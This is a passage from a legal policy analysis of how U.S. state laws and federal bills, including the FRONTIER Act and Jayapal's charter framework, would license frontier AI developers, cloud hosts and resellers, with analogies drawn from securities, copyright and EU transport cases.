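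The three state laws differ on outside evaluators and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York considered making developers hire outside evaluators but settled on requiring them to disclose whether they used one. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

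Other states have considered similar laws. Utah's HB 286 would have used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration opposed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft. According to the law firm DLA Piper, cited in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft's rules on developers appeared to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws.

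The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's definition of "deploy" almost word for word, including the exception for developing and evaluating a model. It also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. But it measures a developer's size over the previous 36 months, and looks at spending as well as revenue:

- A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
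- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

These figures include those of a developer's affiliates. A developer must pass both tests to count as large, so a company that has spent $3 billion on training and earned nothing would not qualify.

The bill covers internal use in more detail than California's definitions. Every three months, a large developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following its safety framework. The developer could forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises.

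A developer that significantly changes how it offers a model would have to publish a new report if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. The rule applies to the developer's own changes. Much like SB 53, the bill is unclear about whose computation counts when a company modifies someone else's model.

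### A filing worded like a licence

The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and renew it every year. The developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current statement on file and has paid a fee. This wording resembles a licence requirement, but the statement contains only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no express power to refuse it.

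A cloud company that serves another developer's model also "operates" it in the ordinary sense, but it has to file only if it is itself a large frontier developer. Amazon could become one, because it trains its own Nova models. If a Nova model passed 10^26 operations, Amazon would have to file before operating any frontier model, apparently including Claude. One statement would cover the whole company, so the burden on Amazon would be small.

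The bill creates a licence for auditors. A very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether its safety measures are adequate. The organisation must report at least every six months. The developer must give it access to records, staff and systems, but does not need a favourable report before releasing a model.

### Emergency orders

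The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. This power covers every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

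An order could apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access. The Secretary could, for example, block a model on one cloud platform while letting the developer continue its own service.

An order would also bind anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer in the restricted activity. This would normally include a cloud company that resells the model. In June, AWS had no clear answer on whether Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied to the copy of Fable 5 on Bedrock. Under the bill, AWS would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day if it knew of an order and kept selling the model.

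A customer that runs its own copy could more easily argue that the order does not bind it. Suppose a hospital bought a model's weights a year ago and no longer deals with the developer. The order would cover modified versions of the model, and even later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the bill binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people acting with them, and the hospital could say that it is acting alone.

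The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a renewable final order for 90 days. A developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar dispute could end before a judge considered it.

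Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes this procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure might not have prevented the June order. Commerce would have had to use it if the reason for the order was that Fable 5 could help cause a catastrophic cyberattack. But if the reason was that foreign military intelligence might use the model, Commerce could have argued that its export powers were unaffected.

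### Trahan's new version

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas of risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The bill does not count a company that is "solely a deployer" of a model as a developer. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that states could keep their rules for deployers and users. California might therefore be able to regulate how Amazon offers Claude, but not add to Anthropic's duties in those areas.

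The bill does not define "deployer". Amazon builds Nova but only hosts Claude, so it counts as "solely a deployer" for Claude only if the test applies to each model separately. The bill refers to a deployer of "the artificial intelligence model", which supports applying the test model by model.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of these reported changes would give cloud hosts new duties.

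Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Politico reported them. Trahan may go ahead without him, and her party will have majorities in both houses from January, but she would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

### The proposals of Blumenthal and Hawley

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system in September 2023. Companies would have had to apply to an independent oversight body for a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The requirement covered developing a model, so a cloud company would not have needed a licence merely to host one. The proposal was a short outline and set no threshold for computing power.

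The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the model would not have to pass the tests before release. A company that only hosts another developer's model does not appear to have to take part.

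### Powers to block a release

By September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of the most capable AI models if it judged them unsafe. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says that developers would also have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would cover cloud hosts.

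Under the reported terms, developers would not have to apply for permission. The government would have to act against a particular model. If it could act before release, a developer might show officials the model in advance to avoid an unexpected late intervention, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would make a release harder to stop. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

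In a framework published in June, Anthropic suggested covering developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The framework would not require anyone to get a licence. Its duties would fall on developers, and none for cloud hosts appear in the published accounts.

Anthropic had lost two products to a letter that took effect the same evening, so it has an interest in making the government go to court first. Its proposal would give a developer a hearing before it lost any sales, but a dangerous model would stay in use while the government prepared its case. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the model first and prove the danger later.

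Other members of Congress want stronger controls. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release certain models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If developers could not release a model without a favourable audit, the requirement would work much like a licence, though an auditor would decide.

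Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two further bills. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress created a federal safety agency. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after some catastrophic incidents.

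### Charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. It would require a licence to be an AI company at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Every charter would have to be approved again after 10 years.

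A chartered company would need separate federal approval to release a high-risk system, which would first undergo tests in a government facility. Federal inspectors could order the company to shut a system down. The company would have to give board seats to a union representative, a safety specialist and a public-interest advocate.

Jayapal argues that a few technology companies already dominate the market and are building AI in the same way. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the framework because the government already requires banks, pharmaceutical companies and nuclear operators to meet conditions before they can operate. According to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, the government could revoke a company's charter for especially harmful acts. That would threaten a large company far more than most fines.

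Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", so a business cannot tell whether it needs a charter. In banking, which Khan uses as a comparison, regulators can start from recognised activities such as taking deposits.

A supermarket chain worth $20 billion might build its own model to predict demand for milk. If building any model makes a company an AI company, the chain would need approval from Congress to keep using the software. It would also have to give up its supermarkets, because a chartered company could not own a retail business. A narrower definition could cover only companies whose main business is AI, but then Amazon, one of the companies Jayapal wants to regulate, could say that its main business is retail.

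The framework would also forbid companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal, when asked in December, confirmed that Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems.

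Amazon's data centres are clearly infrastructure, and its Nova models are presumably AI systems. Bedrock is harder to classify because it combines Amazon's servers with access to other developers' models. If Bedrock is infrastructure, Amazon could sell off Nova and continue to host Claude. If Bedrock is an AI system, Amazon would have to give up either Bedrock or its data centres. A new owner of Bedrock could then rent Amazon's servers and sell the same service to the same customers.

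A developer that owns its data centres would face a similar choice. It could sell them and rent computing power from the buyer, but it would then depend on a cloud company, even though the separation is meant to protect developers from cloud companies.

### A small developer and a large host

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue was $80 million last year and $120 million over the past three years. It spent $1.3 billion on AI in those three years, including $700 million last year. A cloud company with $100 billion in annual sales runs the model and sells access to it. The cloud company does not own the start-up and has never trained a frontier model.

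| Law or bill | Start-up | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, but not a large one | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer | No regular duties; an emergency order would bind it if it knew of the order and kept selling the model with the start-up |
| Anthropic's draft | No duties, if the draft uses the June thresholds | No duties for this model |

The start-up is large under the FRONTIER Act because its revenue exceeds $50 million and its spending exceeds $1 billion over three years. California's threshold is based only on revenue, and the start-up is far below the required $500 million. The start-up's revenue and spending last year are both below Anthropic's thresholds.

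The cloud company has almost no duties in any of these cases, although it knows who the customers are and can cut them off. The start-up may not be able to see how customers use its model. If it has to report serious incidents, it may depend on the cloud company to tell it about them.

The result would change in California if the cloud company bought a controlling stake in the start-up. Their revenues would count together, and the start-up would become a large frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but its definition mentions only companies connected through an intermediary. A literal reading might exclude a parent company that owned the start-up directly, though this gap is probably a drafting mistake.

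### The four arrangements under the state laws and bills

In this table, a large American developer supplies a frontier model to a hospital in Ohio. The second column applies the definition that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act share.

| Arrangement | Does the developer "deploy" the model? | Who must obey a FRONTIER Act emergency order? | Who needs a charter under Jayapal's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
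| Direct access | Yes | Developer | Developer |
| Platform resale | Yes, by making the model available to the cloud company | Developer, and the cloud company once it knows of the order | Developer; unclear for the cloud company |
| Member access | Yes, unless the hospital mainly evaluates the model | Developer, and the hospital if it knows of the order and acts with the developer | Developer; unclear for the hospital |
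| Customer-held copy | Yes | Developer; the hospital only if it knows of the order and acts with the developer | Developer; unclear for the hospital |

The FRONTIER Act would normally require a developer to publish its report on a new model by the day it deploys the model. If the members must keep the model confidential for security reasons, the developer could delay publication until a wider release, but it would have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time the first member got access.

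## Should the rule follow the function or the legal form?

Suppose two hospitals ask the same AI model the same question and get the same answer, but one queries the developer's server and the other runs its own copy. A function-based rule would start from what they have in common. A form-based rule would look at how each hospital got the model, which is easier to establish, but it can treat similar arrangements differently.

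### The case for function

A government worried that someone will use a model to attack a power grid has much the same reason for concern whether the attacker buys a copy, rents one or pays for queries. A rule that covers only one of these encourages customers to choose another. After BIS restricted chip sales to China, for example, Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad.

Companies also gain nothing under a function-based rule by changing an arrangement's legal form. Lawyers can turn the sale of a server into a five-year lease, or customers into members, without changing anything in the data centre.

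In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers according to their capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. Only vetted organisations could use the top tier. Each system goes into the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, so a developer could not move a frontier model to a lower tier by selling it as a teaching aid.

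However, Toh and Jain would also ban developers from publishing the weights of top-tier models. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's published models with less than $200 of computing power. The developer can cut off only the first hospital, so the two don't pose quite the same risk. A function-based rule has to take account of whether the developer can cut off a user, as well as what the model can do.

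Heim and Egan (2023) drew the same distinction for chips in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. An exporter loses control of a chip after selling it, but a cloud host can stop renting it out at any time. This was one of their reasons for opposing a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese companies.

### The case for form

Companies need to know in advance whether they need a licence, especially when a mistake can lead to prosecution. The Institute for Law and AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, which is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

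Broad wording also gives officials more discretion. The same article describes an American law against using a computer "without authorization". On a literal reading, millions of people broke it by sharing passwords or checking social media at work. Prosecutors charged a few of them before the courts narrowed the law. An official with power over anyone who "provides access to an AI capability" could similarly pursue one developer and ignore its competitors.

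A broad rule can also cover ordinary software by accident. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a Texas bill on AI systems that help make important decisions. Under the bill, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. A licence for "giving someone the use of AI" could similarly cover a company that sells accounting software with a built-in assistant.

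### How each side answers the other

Supporters of function reply that clear limits also help people who want to avoid them. BIS restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, and Nvidia designed slightly different ones that it could still sell to China. BIS restricted those a year later.

Supporters of form-based rules can answer that Nvidia at least knew what it was allowed to sell. BIS could then change the rule for everyone, but a company that misjudges a vague rule can't undo a sale.

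An agency can make a function-based rule more predictable by publishing examples and answering companies' questions, but only if it stands by its answers. Many lawyers relied on BIS's opinions about cloud computing until BIS announced in 2026 that some rentals had needed a licence since 2023.

The argument for following function is strongest when a rule covers a few large developers and cloud companies, which can afford lawyers and ask officials about doubtful cases. It is much weaker when a rule might cover thousands of small businesses.

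### Ralston Purina's "key employees"

American companies must register most public offers of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the law exempts sales "not involving any public offering". Ralston Purina sold nearly $2 million of shares to its staff between 1947 and 1951 without registering them. It argued that the offers were private because only "key employees" could buy, a term it used for anyone ambitious whom managers thought likely to be promoted. The buyers included a stenographer, a bakeshop foreman and a vet.

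In *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company. The registration law was meant to give investors the information they needed, so the Court asked whether the company's employees needed its protection. An offer to people "able to fend for themselves" would be private. Senior executives might qualify because they already had the information, but Ralston Purina had not shown that its other employees did.

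The SEC also asked the Court to hold that an offer to a large number of people could never be private. The Court refused, though it said the SEC could use a numerical threshold to decide which cases to investigate.

On this reasoning, a developer could not avoid a licence for public services just by calling its customers "members" or "trusted partners". It would have to show that the licence served no purpose for that group. But securities law protects the buyer, while an AI licence mostly protects other people from what the user might do. A court could therefore borrow the Supreme Court's method of looking at the law's purpose, but not its test of whether investors can fend for themselves, which a team of skilled hackers would easily pass.

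In 1982 the SEC adopted clearer rules, called Regulation D. They let a company sell shares privately to any number of "accredited" investors, such as people with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home, and to up to 35 others who understand the investment. A company that meets the conditions doesn't have to show that its investors can fend for themselves. An AI law could combine a function-based rule with a similar safe harbour.

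### Aereo's antennas

The American company Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet almost live, and did not pay the broadcasters. Under copyright law it needed their permission to transmit programmes to the public "by means of any device or process". Aereo therefore gave each viewer a separate tiny antenna and a separate copy of the programme. It argued that it only supplied equipment that each subscriber used to make a private transmission.

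In *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Aereo. The majority thought Aereo was very like the cable companies that Congress had changed the law to cover in 1976. The Court acknowledged that Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber chose a programme, whereas the older cable systems had transmitted constantly, but it did not think this difference mattered enough to change the result.

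WILMap's case entry *American Broadcasting Cos., Inc. v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014) quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent, which said that Aereo "does not perform at all". Techdirt's *Supreme Court Uses The Bizarre 'Looks Like A Cable Duck' Test* complained that the majority had ignored how the service worked and the careful steps Aereo took to comply. Aereo lost even though it had followed the wording of the law closely, and this kind of result is the usual objection to function-based rules.

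Aereo then asked for the special copyright licence that lets cable companies carry broadcasts for a set fee. The Copyright Office and a federal judge refused to treat it as a cable company for that purpose, and it filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Aereo needed permission because it resembled a cable company, but it could not use the licence available to cable companies. A function-based AI law should make everyone who needs a licence eligible to apply for one.

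The comparison with remote access to AI is limited because Congress had already decided that cable companies needed permission, so the Court only had to decide whether Aereo was similar enough to them. Congress has not yet decided that using a chip or model over a network counts as an export. The Court also expressly left questions about cloud computing for later cases. *Aereo* would be more useful to the government against a company that disguised a transfer of model weights as a service.

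### Uber in Barcelona

In 2014 Elite Taxi, an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued Uber for unfair competition. Neither Uber nor its non-professional drivers had the licences the city required for taxi services. Uber said it only ran an app connecting drivers with passengers. If that was right, EU rules protecting online services would have limited Spain's power to require it to have a licence.

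The EU's Court of Justice decided in *Elite Taxi v. Uber* (2017) that Uber's app was part of a transport service. Without the app, its drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have found them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the rides, because it set maximum fares, collected the money and could exclude drivers. EU countries could therefore regulate Uber under their transport laws. In 2019 the court treated Airbnb as an online intermediary, partly because its hosts set their own prices.

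The Uber case is the closest of the three to platform resale. Amazon runs the models on Bedrock, bills the customers and can suspend them, so it has considerable influence over the service. A website that lists AI models and sends customers to the developers has very little. Under the Uber test, a court could treat Amazon as a supplier of AI and the website as an intermediary.

But the Court decided only which body of EU law applied to Uber, not how to divide duties between Uber and its drivers. Dividing duties is harder for AI because the developer behind a cloud platform may be a large company that the government can license directly.

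### When a measure stops matching its purpose

Most rules use a measurable proxy for what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the proxy doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The rule may then cover harmless activities, miss harmful ones, or both.

The article's examples include a 1992 American law on copying music at home, which was obsolete within six years. Congress expected people to buy digital tape recorders, so it required royalties on the sale of digital recording equipment. But the law's definition of a digital musical recording excluded music stored on a computer's hard drive. A court later found that an early MP3 player fell outside the law because it copied music from a computer.

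*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a similar problem with American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the controls applied to computers that could do more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had raised the limit to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could also link many computers below the limit to make a more powerful one. The government kept this measure until 2006.

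BIS's limit on renting chips could become outdated in the same way. If a later chip were ten times as fast as Nvidia's B300, 23 of them would exceed the limit, even if they had become ordinary office equipment. Better training methods would also let a company do more with the chips it could still rent freely. But BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so it has dealt with the linking of machines that made the supercomputer controls ineffective.

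The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. But it acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns against simply replacing each measure when it fails, and recommends oversight systems that can detect when their own measures are becoming unreliable. BIS could, for example, check every year whether the companies above its limit are still the ones it is worried about.

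### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid this problem by regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample wording would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so this year. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology.

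They use OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of a model that a threshold based on training compute can miss. This small model, released in 2024, was better at mathematics and coding than many larger ones, but probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that applied to companies would still cover OpenAI.

Such a rule also avoids disputes about when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or offering to customers. Regulators could look at risks that don't come from any single model, such as a disloyal employee or the theft of a valuable training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

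A developer might split itself into several companies to stay below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat connected companies as one, and that there are few enough leading developers for such a split to be obvious. They are less confident about a future in which much cheaper models become dangerous. Rules for the largest companies would still be useful then, but would not be enough.

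Like the state laws, the proposal leaves out a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model. If a start-up that spends $700 million a year on research uses such a host, the rules cover neither company.

A second cloud company might offer the start-up the same service but also spend $2 billion a year developing its own models. The rule would cover this company, and regulators could perhaps inspect how it protected the start-up's weights. The rule would therefore treat the two hosts differently for a reason unrelated to the start-up's model. To fix this, lawmakers could add a separate threshold for companies that hold or run powerful models for others, which would bring back a test based on function.

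### Who should need the licence?

Lawmakers could require every company in the chain to hold a licence, or only one responsible company, or only the developer, in which case cloud hosts would have lighter duties.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| License every company | Officials can check each company's part of the work | One service may need several licences |
| License one responsible company | Only one application and one decision | That company may not know who the users are |
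| License the developer; hosts identify customers and report | Officials assess the model once and hosts check the customers they deal with | It misses customers who run copies on their own servers |

Smith proposes separate licences for data centres, developers and the release of models, which is close to the first approach. Separate licences would let officials set detailed conditions for each stage. But if a reseller and its own resellers also needed licences, a single refusal could interrupt a service for thousands of customers.

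The June order against Anthropic was an example of the second approach. It depended on the cloud companies' cooperation.

The third approach draws on work by Heim and colleagues, who compare cloud hosts to banks. Under rules against money laundering, banks must identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. Heim and Egan suggested that cloud hosts should check customers whose use of computing power passes a very high threshold. Customers might divide their work among several hosts to stay below the threshold, so hosts would also share information about customers approaching it.

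The Commerce Department proposed rules of this kind in January 2024. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Customers would not have needed a licence. The proposal applied to services on which customers could run software they chose, so it did not cover someone who only queried a finished model.

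Commerce does not appear to have finalized these rules. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement. The revocation did not affect a January 2021 order that called for rules on identifying customers, so Commerce could still adopt that part.

These checks are harder to apply to ordinary use than to training. Ansari points out that training usually involves a few large customers running long jobs, while a finished model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

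The third approach is probably best when separate companies develop and host a model. The developer knows most about the model's dangers, while the host usually knows more about the customers. For copies on customers' own servers, the government would need another rule, such as a licence for delivering the weights.

### Tools for drafting

Ball's draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), defines four types of "distribution mode" for a model: publishing the weights, publishing them with the code and training data, letting people use a hosted model, and supplying a model on a device. Courts would consider the mode in lawsuits over harm involving AI. Ball did not intend the mode to trigger a licence requirement, and in the draft he prefers lawsuits to licensing.

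The definition would be only partly useful in a licence law. It separates hosted models from published ones, but direct access, platform resale and member access would all count as hosted use, even though a different company may control access in each case.

Ball's draft also includes a test of who had "material control" of an AI system. A company meets it only if it had both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify the system. If a licence law used this test, a cloud company could easily avoid needing a licence. It could promise in its contracts never to interfere with customers' models, giving up the legal authority while keeping the technical ability.

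Lawmakers could apply the rule to any company with either the ability or the authority to cut off access, but that might cover too many companies. An electricity supplier, for example, can shut down a data centre. A better test would be whether a company can give or refuse access to a particular user. This would cover Amazon for its Bedrock customers but not the electricity supplier.

Rules on linked companies stop a group from staying below a threshold by dividing its spending or customers among subsidiaries. Ball's draft counts companies together if one controls at least 25 per cent of the votes in another. This would catch a developer that split its research among three subsidiaries. But a start-up that had spent only $40 million on AI would also count as a large developer if a company with a $5 billion research budget bought a quarter of its voting shares.

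A numerical threshold gives companies certainty, but they can use that certainty to stay just below it. Lawmakers could follow the Supreme Court's suggestion in *Ralston Purina* and use the number to decide whom to investigate. Or they could exempt companies below the threshold, except those that deliberately split up their activities.

Exemptions should also describe what a service does. An exemption for "customer service software" would encourage companies to use that name. An exemption for software that can only answer questions about a customer's own orders would be harder to abuse, although officials would have to judge how reliably the software refuses other requests.

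### One trigger, tried on three cases

Suppose a government has published a list of dangerous models and adopts this rule:

> A person needs a licence to let anyone else use a listed model, whether by running it for them, supplying its weights or decryption keys, or passing on access. A person lets others use a model if they can decide whether a particular user gets to use it. Companies under common control count as one person.

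Suppose a hospital uses a listed model through a cloud company to summarise patients' records. The cloud company needs a licence because it decides whether the hospital gets an account. But the hospital decides which doctors can log in, so on a literal reading of the rule it needs a licence too. The government could fix this by treating employees as part of their employer. The hospital would still need a licence to give a self-employed surgeon a login, or to offer patients a chatbot that used the model only to tell them about visiting hours.

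A reseller needs a licence if it opens accounts for its customers and can close them, even if it calls itself a marketplace or an agent. If it only introduces customers to the developer for a commission, it doesn't need one. The cloud company that supplies the reseller and the developer that supplies the cloud company also need licences. The developer's licence could cover companies further down the chain that agreed to identify their customers, which would avoid three applications for one service.

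The reseller could also try to avoid the rule by building a system that accepted anyone who paid and that it could not change afterwards. It could then say that it had no power to decide who used the model. To avoid rewarding it for giving up control, the government would need to cover anyone who sets up such a system. Or the reseller might call itself a consultancy, put its customers' questions to the model and send back the answers. A court might see through this, as the Supreme Court did with Aereo's antennas. But it would be hard to write a rule that covered this reseller and left out a real consultancy that used the model for its own work.

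If 12 small banks set up a company that buys access to a listed model and shares it among them, the company needs a licence because it decides which banks can log in, even if it calls them members. A large bank with 12 subsidiaries can do the same without a licence because the rule treats the whole group as one person. The group may have far more employees using the model than the 12 small banks combined.

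The government could exempt the small banks' company if the developer's licence named every member. That would be practical for 12 banks, but an association of 300 hospitals would need the developer's licence changed whenever another hospital joined.
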